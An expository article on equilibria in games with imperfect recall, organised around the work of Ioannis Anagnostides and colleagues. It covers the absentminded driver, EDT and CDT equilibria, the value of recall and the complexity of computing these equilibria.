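# Ioannis Anagnostides on Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall

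## What is a game with imperfect recall, and what counts as an equilibrium in it?

Ioannis Anagnostides is a computer scientist who works on problems that combine machine learning and game theory. According to his profile on Underline, a library of conference talks, he is a doctoral student of Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University and graduated from the National Technical University of Athens.

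Part of his research concerns games with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something it once knew or did. For decades after Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, game theorists mostly left such games out, because human forgetting is hard to predict and so hard to model. Forgetting is easier to model when it is designed into a system. Programs for large poker games drop old details of a hand so that the rest fits in memory, and a medical system may have to delete what it learned about patients it turned down. A team game, in which the members share one payoff but not their information, is mathematically equivalent to a game with a single player who forgets, at each member's turn, whatever only the other members know.

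Anagnostides has co-written three papers on the subject. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) asked how much a player gains by remembering. Anagnostides was third of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) analysed the speed of regret matching, a simple learning algorithm. He is also third author of *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a February 2026 preprint in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of test problems and compared algorithms on them.

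The main results on how hard such games are to solve come from his colleagues. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, covers games with one player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Tewolde, Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and four others, covers games with many players. Anagnostides is not an author of either paper, though he is thanked in the 2024 paper's acknowledgments for "fruitful discussions".

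### Trees, infosets and forgetting

A game tree shows everything that can happen in a game. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches an endpoint, which specifies a payoff for every player. At most nodes a player picks the branch, but at a chance node it is drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Players do not always know which node they have reached, so the description of a game also sorts each player's nodes into information sets, or infosets, which are groups of nodes that the player cannot tell apart. All nodes in one infoset must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the actions available.

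A player has perfect recall if, within each of its infosets, every node is reached through the same sequence of the player's own infosets and actions. If two nodes in an infoset have different sequences, the player has forgotten information that would have distinguished them, so it has imperfect recall. An infoset can also contain many nodes without any forgetting, as in poker, where a player can't see the opponent's hand.

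Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall in which a single play of the game can enter the same infoset more than once, so the player cannot tell whether it has been there before.

A behavioral strategy gives the probability of each action at each infoset. The player draws again on every visit to an infoset, with the same probabilities, because it cannot tell the visits apart. It could instead toss a coin once before play and use the result to choose a complete plan, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. That would require the player to remember the result, so the papers discussed here leave mixed strategies aside.

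### The absentminded driver

Most of the modern debate goes back to an example from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar, planning the way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If the driver passes both, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at the second one the driver will not remember having passed the first.

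Without randomizing, the driver can never get home. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. Tossing a coin at each junction already pays 1.25. More generally, if the driver continues with probability p at each junction, home comes up with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Setting p = 2/3 is the optimal strategy, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff judged before play begins. The gain from randomizing depends on the absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce John Isbell's 1957 result that in a one-player game without absentmindedness, some strategy with no randomization does at least as well as any behavioral strategy.

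Now put the driver at a junction. Under the plan p = 2/3, a trip passes the first junction once and the second 2/3 of a time on average, so it seems natural to believe "this is the first" with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. The driver reconsiders p, and supposes that a new value will apply here and at any junction still to come. From the first junction the new p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Weighted by the beliefs, the expected payoff is

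0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

and its maximum lies at p = 1/3. For a general belief α in being at the first junction, the best value is (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that is negative, and it equals 2/3 only when α = 1.

So the driver wants to abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. By this calculation, switching raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Judged from the bar, switching is a mistake, because p = 1/3 at both junctions is worth only 1, less than the original plan's 4/3. The only plan the driver would not want to change by this kind of calculation is p = 4/9, which is worth 32/27 (about 1.19), also less than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict in it. One is to stick to an optimal plan unless information or tastes change, and the other is to maximize expected payoff at every moment given what you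 believe.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the planning and action stages do differ, but that this creates no inconsistency. The later *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise holds that the driver only appears to be in danger of reneging on the plan. The apparent conflict seems to arise because the belief of 0.6 takes the old p = 2/3 as settled for any junction already passed, while the payoffs apply the new p to every junction ahead. The driver thus treats a decision at one visit to the infoset as controlling later visits but not earlier ones, even though the evidence is the same at each.

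### Two ways out

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what its action causes. Continuing at this junction does not cause the driver to continue at the other one, so a CDT driver varies the action on the present visit alone and assumes p = 2/3 on any other visit, earlier or later. With the same 0.6 belief of being at the first junction, exiting now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing now yields an expected 2 from the first junction (a one-third chance of home and a two-thirds chance of the motel) and 1 from the second, so its expected payoff is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan. Multiplied by the 5/3 visits that a trip contains on average, both payoffs become 8/3, a value used again below. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves proposed this "modified multiself" approach and proved that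 every optimal strategy satisfies its condition.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent counts everything its action is evidence for. Since the driver reasons identically at both junctions, choosing p at one is evidence of choosing the same p at the other, whether that visit is earlier or later. An EDT driver therefore evaluates each p as if it applied at every visit. The beliefs that go with EDT assign probabilities to whole trips rather than to individual visits. Each complete trip keeps the probability it had in the bar, scaled up only if some trips would never have reached a junction, and here every trip reaches one. The driver's expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², the same as the planner's, and the best p is still 2/3.

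The two styles of belief get their names from another puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? Thirders answer 1/3, since in the long run one waking in three follows heads. Halvers answer 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake. The driver's 0.6 comes from generalizing the thirder's rule, which means weighting each node by how often play visits it. The whole-trip beliefs generalize a halver's rule and are known as generalized double halving.

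Which belief is correct is still in dispute, but *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, by Conitzer, describes how to test a belief through the decisions it leads to. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, at each waking Beauty may take a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. A halver who values one waking at a time accepts, and so wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. A halver who follows EDT declines, because accepting once means accepting at both tails wakings, which loses $0.45 on average. A thirder who follows CDT also declines, because the expected loss is $0.30 per waking.

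The pairing of decision theory and beliefs therefore matters. If the CDT driver has halver beliefs, the probability of being at the first junction becomes 2/3. Exiting now then scores 4/3 and continuing scores 5/3, so the driver no longer wants to follow the plan. If the EDT driver has thirder beliefs, the best p is about 0.53. In a 2022 working paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed how each decision theory fits with each belief, and whether choices made from the player's position inside the game can be reasonable from the position before it. For the two good pairings they can, in the sense that an optimal strategy always passes. This does not settle whether only optimal strategies pass.

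### Payoffs are polynomials

The player's expected payoff in the whole game is a polynomial in the probabilities their strategy assigns to actions. The chance of reaching an endpoint is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, some of which are fixed by chance nodes and the rest set by the player's strategy. Multiplying each endpoint's payoff by the chance of reaching it and adding up the results gives the polynomial. It contains powers only if the player is absentminded, meaning that a path can enter the same infoset more than once. If a path enters an infoset twice and takes the same action both times, that action's probability is squared.

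Conversely, any polynomial over strategies of this kind is the payoff of some one-player game, as Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) and Tewolde and colleagues (2023) showed. The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives the example 2x²y − 3xyz, with each variable between 0 and 1. A chance node picks one of the two terms with equal probability. Each variable becomes an infoset with two actions, left and right, and each occurrence of the variable becomes a visit to that infoset. The player gets a payoff only by going left at every visit. The payoff is 4 for the first term and −6 for the second, which are the coefficients doubled because each term is picked half the time. On the branch for x²y, the player visits the infoset for x twice and cannot tell the visits apart. Solving one-player games with imperfect recall is thus the same problem as maximizing polynomials, and the hardness results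 follow from this equivalence.

The same 2026 paper extends the driver example to three junctions. The driver gets 0 for exiting at the first or second junction, 10 for exiting at the third, and 1 for never exiting. If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e = 1 − c at each junction, the expected payoff is 10c²e + c³, or 10c² − 9c³.

Treat c and e for a moment as separate variables and differentiate with respect to c. The product rule changes one factor at a time and leaves the others alone, and each factor c is one visit to a junction. The three contributions are:

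- continuing for certain at the first junction: c² + 10ce
- reaching the second junction and continuing there: c(c + 10e)
- reaching the third junction and continuing there: c²

They add up to 3c² + 20ce, which is the derivative of 10c²e + c³ with respect to c. Each line is what a CDT player computes when changing the action on one visit and keeping the old strategy everywhere else, weighted by how often that visit happens. In general, the partial derivative of the payoff with respect to an action equals the CDT score of that action under thirder beliefs, multiplied by the expected number of visits to the infoset. In the two-junction example, both derivatives are 8/3, which is a CDT score of 8/5 times 5/3 expected visits.

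### Nash, EDT and CDT equilibrium

Three definitions follow, in descending order of how much a player may change at once.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by switching to another behavioral strategy while the others keep theirs. With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal strategy.

A strategy is an EDT equilibrium if the player cannot do better by changing the action at any one infoset, on every visit to it, while keeping the rest of the strategy fixed. The new action may be randomized. This definition does not need the halver beliefs, because the player's action at an infoset cannot affect whether play ever reaches it. Dividing by the probability of reaching the infoset therefore does not change which action is better.

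A CDT equilibrium is a strategy that the player cannot improve by changing the action on only one visit to an infoset. By the product rule above, this means that within each infoset, all actions in use have the same partial derivative, and no unused action has a larger one. Optimization theorists call such strategies Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points, where no small permitted change raises the objective to first order. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CDT equilibria of a one-player game are exactly the KKT points of its payoff polynomial. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with a closely related characterization by derivatives, which builds on Piccione and Rubinstein's proof.

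Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first holds because no change to a player's strategy raises their payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and changing play at one infoset on every visit is one such change. The second holds because if the payoff had a positive slope for a change on a single visit, a small enough shift in the same direction on every visit would also raise the payoff, which is impossible in an EDT equilibrium.

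Neither statement holds in reverse. An EDT equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. The payoff is 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and 0 for a mismatch. "Left, left" is an EDT equilibrium, because switching at either infoset while the other choice stays fixed lowers the payoff. It gives half the optimal payoff, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that raising the payoff of 2 makes the shortfall arbitrarily large. A team whose members have settled on the worse of two conventions is in the same position.

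The three-junction game shows that a CDT equilibrium need not be an EDT equilibrium. Suppose the driver always exits, so c = 0 and e = 1. The derivatives for continuing, 3c² + 20ce, and for exiting, 10c², are then both 0. Neither action has a larger derivative than the other, so c = 0 is a CDT equilibrium, with value 0. A driver who always exits can only ever be at the first junction. Continuing there once leads to the second junction, where the driver exits and still gets nothing. Reaching the third junction, where exiting yields 10, takes two departures from the plan, but CDT considers only one at a time.

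An EDT driver changes all visits together and so gains by leaving c = 0, because the payoff, 10c² − 9c³, is positive for every c above 0. Its slope, 20c − 27c², is zero at c = 20/27, where the payoff is 4000/2187, about 1.83. The strategy c = 20/27 is optimal and, as there is only one infoset, it is also the only EDT equilibrium. The CDT equilibria are c = 20/27 and c = 0. The second satisfies the first-order condition even though it is the worst strategy in the game.

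EDT and CDT equilibria can differ only under absentmindedness, when a play can enter the same infoset more than once. Otherwise, "every visit" and "one visit" mean the same thing, so the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. If each player has only one infoset, EDT equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria.

### Several players, and where to measure a gain

A one-player game always has an optimal strategy, since a polynomial on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum, and by the chain above it then has equilibria of all three kinds. A game with more players may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again when striking the ball, having forgotten the first pick, and spoils the shot if the two differ. Neither shooter nor goalkeeper can favour a side in equilibrium, because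 the other would exploit it. But if both randomize evenly, the shooter's average payoff is 0, and picking the same side for certain both times would raise it to 1, so no equilibrium exists. In multiplayer games with absentmindedness, EDT equilibria can fail to exist too. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the modified multiself approach to many players and showed that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium.

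When an algorithm can only get close to an equilibrium, it matters whether gains from deviating are measured from inside an infoset (the *de se* view) or from before the game (the *ex ante* view). Suppose a player reaches some infoset with probability 0.001 and chooses badly there, forgoing a payoff of 1. The loss is 1 in the *de se* view but only 0.001 in the *ex ante* view, where the strategy is very nearly an equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein used the *de se* view, which suits a person who cares about their current situation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that the *ex ante* view is a better fit for teams and designed agents. The *ex ante* view also avoids a technical problem, because at an infoset that play never reaches, the *de se* view requires a belief conditional on an impossible event. The 2026 benchmark paper by Tewolde and colleagues also measures gains *ex ante*. It defines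 an approximate CDT equilibrium as a strategy where the gain from changing play on one visit to any infoset, calculated from the slopes of the payoff polynomial, is at most a small ε.

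## Can a player be worse off for remembering more?

A player alone in a game can always ignore what it remembers, so extra memory never lowers the best payoff it can get. Extra memory can still hurt when there are other players, or when a lone player settles into a suboptimal equilibrium. Berker and colleagues examined both cases and also worked out how much a player can lose by forgetting.

### Adding memory and nothing else

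To measure the value of memory, they compare a game with a version of it in which one player forgets nothing. This version, the perfect recall refinement, keeps the tree, the payoffs and the other players' infosets, and splits only that player's infosets. Two nodes stay in the same infoset only if the player reaches both through the same sequence of its own infosets and actions. Any other refinement that gives the player perfect recall must also make these splits, so this one adds as little information as possible.

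The value of recall is the player's payoff in the refinement divided by its payoff in the original game, with all payoffs zero or higher. A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the definition must also specify an equilibrium concept and whether to use the player's best or worst equilibrium. With perfect recall, the absentminded driver always gets home and earns 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall under optimal play is 3.

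A small game in Berker and colleagues shows why the refinement has to be minimal. A fair coin, which the player does not see, decides whether there will be one move or two. If there are two, going left and then right pays 3 and anything else pays 0. If there is only one, right pays 1 and left pays 0. All three decision nodes lie in one infoset. If the player goes left with probability q, the expected payoff is

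½ × 3q(1 − q) + ½ × (1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 2/3. With perfect recall the player knows whether it has already moved, but still does not know how the coin landed. Its best plan is to go left first and right if a second move comes, which pays 3 half the time, or 3/2 on average. A player who also saw the coin would collect the 1 in the short game as well, for an average of 2. The value of recall is therefore 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 2.25. Putting 2 in the numerator would credit memory with information that the player never had.

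This separation of memory from information depends on how the modeller draws the tree. Suppose the tree contains an extra step right after the toss, where the player sees the coin, has only one available action, and then forgets what it saw. The player has the same real options as before and still earns 2/3. But with perfect recall the player would now remember the coin, so the value of recall rises to 3. Berker and colleagues prove that such dummy steps can turn any lack of information into a lack of memory.

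### Alice and Bobble

In their main example of harmful memory, Alice has a small sum of money, ε, and is deciding whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble. If she walks away, she keeps ε and Bobble gets 0. If she trusts Bobble, they start with a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, the game ends and Alice is compensated, so she gets 2ε and Bobble gets 0. If it cooperates, it gets access to her money and chooses again. Cooperating again gives Bobble 2 and Alice 1, while taking the money gives Bobble 3 and Alice 0.

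Suppose first that Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real deal, so that both choices lie in one infoset, and that it cooperates there with probability p. Trusting is worth p² + 2ε(1 − p) to Alice. For any ε between 0 and 1 this exceeds ε whatever p is, so she trusts. Bobble's expected payoff is then

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which keeps rising until p = 1. Bobble would like to defect in the real deal, where defecting gains it 1, but it cannot do so without also risking defection in the trial, which would cost it 2. So it always cooperates, and the payoffs are 2 for Bobble and 1 for Alice.

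With perfect recall, Bobble can cooperate in the trial and defect afterwards, which is its best plan if Alice trusts it with any positive probability. Trusting would then leave Alice with nothing, so she walks away. Her payoff drops from 1 to ε and Bobble's from 2 to 0, so the value of recall is 0. The result is the same for Nash, EDT and CDT equilibria, because each version of the game has only one CDT equilibrium outcome, which is also the Nash and EDT outcome.

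Berker and colleagues compare this to the Braess paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) has since proposed a value of recall for road networks, defined as a ratio between total travel times with limited and perfect recall.

Bobble's forgetfulness helps only because Alice knows about it. A bot that secretly kept notes would defect, and an investor who suspected as much would stay away. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study players who can commit to forgetting by taking an imaginary pill in view of the others. In one case, a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The seller can safely show it to a buyer who will forget it unless the purchase goes through. They suggest that software could make such a promise believable by running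 on secure hardware, which lets outsiders check what program is running.

### How memory can admit a bad equilibrium

With one player and optimal play, the value of recall is at least 1, because a player with perfect recall can still use any strategy available under imperfect recall. The same holds for the best EDT and CDT equilibria of a one-player game, since these are optimal strategies, but the value can be below 1 for the worst equilibria.

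A player chooses left or right twice. Left followed by left gives a payoff of 1, right followed by left gives a small payoff ε, and any sequence that ends with right gives 0. If the player forgets the first choice before making the second, left is the better second choice whatever the first was. Left is then also the better first choice, so the only equilibrium, under either EDT or CDT, is to go left both times.

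Perfect recall splits the second choice into two infosets, one after left and one after right. The plan "go right, then left; but after a first left, go right" pays ε. Changing only the first choice leads to left followed by right, which pays 0. Changing only the choice after a first left makes no difference, because play never reaches it. No single change helps, so the plan is an EDT equilibrium, and also a CDT equilibrium because no infoset comes up twice in a play. The worst equilibrium payoff has fallen from 1 to ε. The forgetful player could not follow this plan, because it had to choose the same way after a first left as after a first right.

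Berker and colleagues attribute the problem to the equilibrium concepts, which let a player plan foolishly for situations it never reaches. They propose a stricter concept, EDT-Nash equilibrium, which tests a strategy by adding small errors. The test uses fully mixed strategies, which give every action at every infoset positive probability, so the player can reach every part of the game. A strategy passes if some sequence of fully mixed strategies approaches it while the possible gain from changing the action at any one infoset, on every visit, shrinks to zero. The test measures this gain *de se*, dividing the *ex ante* gain by the probability of reaching the infoset.

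An EDT-Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium in which each player's strategy, with the other players' strategies held fixed, either passes this test or reaches every node with the same probability as a strategy that passes. The second option allows a bad plan for a situation that the player's own choices rule out, as long as the strategy would pass with a sensible plan there instead.

In the left-right game, small errors occasionally bring the player to the infoset after a first left. Going right there gives up a payoff of 1 each time, however rarely it happens, so the bad plan fails. Once that choice is corrected, a first left leads to 1 and a first right only to ε, so the rest of the plan fails too.

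Lambert and colleagues had earlier defined the counterpart for CDT, which they called "multiselves Nash equilibrium" and Berker and colleagues call CDT-Nash equilibrium. It uses the same kind of errors, but considers a change on only one visit and divides the gain by the expected number of visits. Lambert and colleagues proved that every finite game has one, though they found the concept more complex and less natural than the three others in their paper. Not every finite game has an EDT-Nash equilibrium, since some lack even an EDT equilibrium.

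The two stricter concepts coincide when there is no absentmindedness, and both coincide with Nash equilibrium under perfect recall. A lone player with perfect recall therefore plays optimally in every equilibrium of either kind, so the value of recall cannot fall below 1 even for the worst equilibrium. Alice and Bobble still lose, because their payoffs fall from one Nash equilibrium to another.

### Partial recall

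The guarantee covers only players who regain all of their memory. A partial recall refinement also splits infosets but need not reach perfect recall. Berker and colleagues show that such a refinement can create a worse EDT-Nash equilibrium. Their example is the earlier game of two matching choices with the sides swapped, so that choosing left twice yields 2, choosing right twice yields 1, and a mismatch yields 0.

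- If the player remembers nothing, both choices share one infoset. An EDT player changes them together, so the only EDT-Nash equilibrium is to go left, for a payoff of 2.
- If the player knows which choice it is making but not what it chose before, there are two infosets, as in the earlier version, and "right, right" becomes an EDT-Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 1.
- If the player remembers everything, only optimal play survives, and the payoff is 2 again.

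The intermediate player can no longer count on its two choices changing together, and it cannot yet respond to the first one. CDT players could never count on this, so "right, right" is an equilibrium for them even with no memory.

Partial recall matters in practice because many game-solving algorithms slow down as the number of infosets grows, so a designer may be able to make only a few splits. Choosing the splits that raise the optimal payoff most is NP-hard, even if the designer can instantly look up the optimal payoff of any one-player game, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. In the proof, chance draws one of n items, and the player sees it, forgets it, and must then name a set that contains it from a list of three-item sets. With n/3 − 1 splits, the player can succeed every time only if some of the listed sets together contain each item exactly once, and deciding whether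 such sets exist is a known hard problem.

### How much can forgetting cost?

When a single player plays optimally, forgetting can lower their payoff only if the game has absentmindedness, chance nodes, or both. Without either, the player can pick the best endpoint before play and assign to each infoset along the path the action that leads there.

Absentmindedness hurts a player when the path to a good endpoint requires different actions at the same infoset. The endpoint's absentmindedness coefficient, α, is a product with one factor for each action the path uses at an infoset it enters more than once. Each factor is the fraction of visits to that infoset on which the path uses the action, raised to the power of the number of times it uses it. If there are no chance nodes, α is the highest probability with which a forgetful player can reach the endpoint. The driver's way home requires one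 "continue" and one "exit" at the same infoset, so α = ½ × ½ = ¼.

With perfect recall and no chance nodes, the player reaches the best endpoint, so the value of recall is at most 1/α for that endpoint. This bound is 4 for the driver. The true value is 3, because the motel's payoff of 1 raises the forgetful driver's best payoff. If the motel's payoff were 0, that best payoff would fall to 1 and the bound would be exact.

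A game with a player called Lenny reaches the bound. Lenny chooses left or right four times, forgetting everything after each choice, and wins 1 only if he chooses left, left, right, right. With memory, he always wins. Without memory, his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which wins with probability 1/16, so the value of recall is 16. Longer versions of the game add rounds in pairs, and each pair multiplies the value of recall by four.

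Chance creates a different problem because the player may need to respond to an event it has forgotten. The branching factor, β, measures this. A chance node's β is the sum of its outcomes' contributions, where each outcome contributes the largest β among the chance nodes below it, or 1 if there are none. A coin toss that leads to a second toss only on heads thus has β = 2 + 1 = 3.

A node's branching factor β limits how many endpoints a strategy without randomization can reach from that node. Suppose there is no absentmindedness, and the best strategy with perfect recall can end at any of m endpoints. Then m is at most the largest β in the game. The strategy's payoff is the sum of the m endpoints' contributions, so at least one endpoint contributes 1/m of the total or more. A forgetful player can aim for that endpoint alone and get its contribution, so the value of recall is at most the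 largest β.

Dory's game attains this bound. Chance picks one of n equally likely outcomes, and Dory must name it twice. She sees the outcome before her first answer but has forgotten it by the second. She would always win if she remembered it, but forgetting reduces her chance of winning to 1/n. The value of recall is therefore n, which equals β.

Berker and colleagues prove that when a game has both absentmindedness and chance, the bounds multiply, so the value of recall under optimal play is at most the largest β divided by the smallest α. This bound can be far above the actual value. In the coin game with one or two moves, β is 2 and the smallest α is 1/4, so the bound is 8, while the value of recall is 2.25.

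A fourth paper on imperfect recall by Anagnostides and colleagues, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), on which he is joint first author, replaces the chance bound with an exact formula. The formula gives the largest value of recall that any choice of payoffs can produce on a given tree without absentmindedness. Each strategy with perfect recall has a graph, with a dot for each endpoint that the strategy can reach. A line joins two dots if their paths need different actions at the same original infoset, so that a forgetful player cannot aim for both. Each dot is then given a weight, so that any set of dots with no lines between them has a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total weight over the whole graph is its fractional chromatic number, and the formula takes the maximum of this number over all strategies with perfect recall.

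In one example, chance picks among five branches arranged in a ring, and each branch conflicts with its two neighbours. A player with perfect recall can win on all five. A player with imperfect recall can win on at most two, because any three include a pair of neighbours. The value of recall is therefore 5/2, half of what the branching factor of 5 would allow.

Earlier research had measured the value of recall under other names for two kinds of games. In 2018, Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti calculated how much a team facing an adversary gains when its members can communicate. Berker and colleagues use this result to show that the value of recall in two-player zero-sum games can reach at least half the number of endpoints. Albert Jiang and colleagues had studied guards who protect targets without coordinating, which is equivalent to a single forgetful guard. If all targets are alike, the worst-case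 value of recall is between 4/3 and about 1.58.

### When play is not optimal

The bounds from α and β assume that the forgetful player finds an optimal strategy. To also cover EDT equilibria, Berker and colleagues borrow from research on the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium among self-interested players with the best outcome they could reach together. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2015 that many such bounds follow from a single property he called smoothness. In the version for imperfect recall, the player's infosets replace the separate players.

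Let u(π) be the payoff of a strategy π, and let Opt be the optimal payoff without perfect recall. A one-player game is (λ, μ)-smooth if there is a reference strategy with the following property. Start from any π, switch a single infoset to the reference strategy, and note the payoff. Averaged over all infosets, this payoff must be at least

λ × Opt − μ × u(π).

If π is an EDT equilibrium, none of these switches improves on u(π), so their average is at most u(π). Hence u(π) ≥ λ × Opt − μ × u(π), which rearranges to

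u(π) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × Opt.

Every EDT equilibrium thus achieves at least a fixed fraction of the optimum. Combined with the earlier result, this means that the value of recall for the worst EDT equilibrium is at most (1 + μ)/λ times the largest β/α. The same bound holds for CDT equilibria if there is no absentmindedness.

In a coverage game, for example, each member of a team chooses once which area to watch, and the team's payoff is the total area covered, so overlapping choices add less. A slightly broader definition of smoothness gives λ = μ = 1, so every EDT equilibrium earns at least half the optimum. Because the game involves no chance or absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most 2.

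The bound is weak when the members' choices have to match. In the matching game above, a player who knows which choice it is making can get stuck at half the optimum, so λ/(1 + μ) cannot exceed 1/2. A larger prize for the better match lowers that limit further.

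## How hard is it to compute these equilibria?

A lone player with perfect recall can find an optimal strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it is unlikely to have a fast general method.

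We can see where the difficulty comes from by turning 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a game. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula satisfies all of its clauses, which look like "x or y or not z". In the game, chance picks a clause and the player gives values for its three variables in turn. At each step the player sees only the name of the current variable and has forgotten everything before it. The payoff is 1 if the answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. Each variable is a single infoset, so the player cannot tailor its answer to the clause, and it can win every time only if the whole formula has a solution.

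This game has no absentmindedness, a depth of four and two actions per infoset. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that one-player games within those limits are NP-hard to solve, and so are games with a single absentminded infoset and a depth of three. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, even approximating the optimal payoff to within a fixed error below 1/8 is NP-hard when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

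### Problems that always have a solution

Every one-player game has an EDT and a CDT equilibrium, so the only question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists sort such search problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution:

- **PLS** (polynomial local search) covers searches that move step by step through a finite set of options, raising a score each time. The search must end, but possibly only after exponentially many steps.
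- **PPAD** covers problems whose solution exists by a fixed-point argument, like the one John Nash used for his equilibrium.
- **CLS** (continuous local search) covers searches that follow a slope through a continuous space until it levels out. It consists of exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Most researchers believe that complete problems for these three classes cannot be solved in polynomial time.

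The difficulty also depends on the required precision. Some games have only irrational equilibria, which a computer cannot write as fractions, so most results allow a small error ε. At inverse-polynomial precision, ε is one divided by a fixed power of the game's size. At inverse-exponential precision, ε can be far smaller, for example when each extra digit of input requires another digit of accuracy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the following results, some of which come from earlier work.

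| Problem | Exact | Inverse-exponential | Inverse-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player: can the payoff reach a target? | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One player: find an EDT equilibrium | no result | PLS-complete* | polynomial time* |
| One player: find a CDT equilibrium | no result | CLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Several players: does a Nash equilibrium exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
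| Several players: does an EDT equilibrium exist? | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium | no result | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

*Membership in the class requires a fixed limit on the number of actions per infoset.

The class ∃ℝ contains questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes some test?", which probably stay hard even for a computer that gets instant answers to NP problems. ∃∀ℝ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᴾ for real numbers.

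For one player, a simple procedure finds an approximate EDT equilibrium. It switches to a new action at an infoset whenever using that action on every visit would gain more than ε. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so it makes at most 1/ε switches. The number of switches is therefore polynomial at inverse-polynomial precision but can be exponential at inverse-exponential precision.

Each switch can itself be hard to compute. At an absentminded infoset, finding the best randomized action means maximizing a polynomial, which is feasible if the number of actions has a fixed limit. Without such a limit, Tewolde and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an EDT equilibrium, even at inverse-polynomial precision, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly and without error. CDT avoids this problem because the gain from changing one visit is linear in the new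 probabilities, so comparing the actions one by one is enough.

Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding just any equilibrium. It is NP-hard to decide whether a one-player game has an EDT or CDT equilibrium that achieves at least a given utility. This is unsurprising, since the best equilibrium is an optimal strategy.

### Several players

With several players, a Nash or EDT equilibrium may not exist, so the table shows how hard it is to decide whether one does. The hardness proof for Nash equilibria builds on the penalty kick, which has no equilibrium. The goalkeeper first chooses whether to walk away, for a payoff of 0, or to stay. If he stays, chance sends the players either to the penalty kick or to a second game, in which it is hard to work out how much the shooter can get. The goalkeeper can't stay in any equilibrium, since the players might then reach the penalty kick. He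 is content to walk away only if the shooter can get at least 0 in the second game. Deciding whether the combined game has an equilibrium therefore requires working out whether the shooter can get that much.

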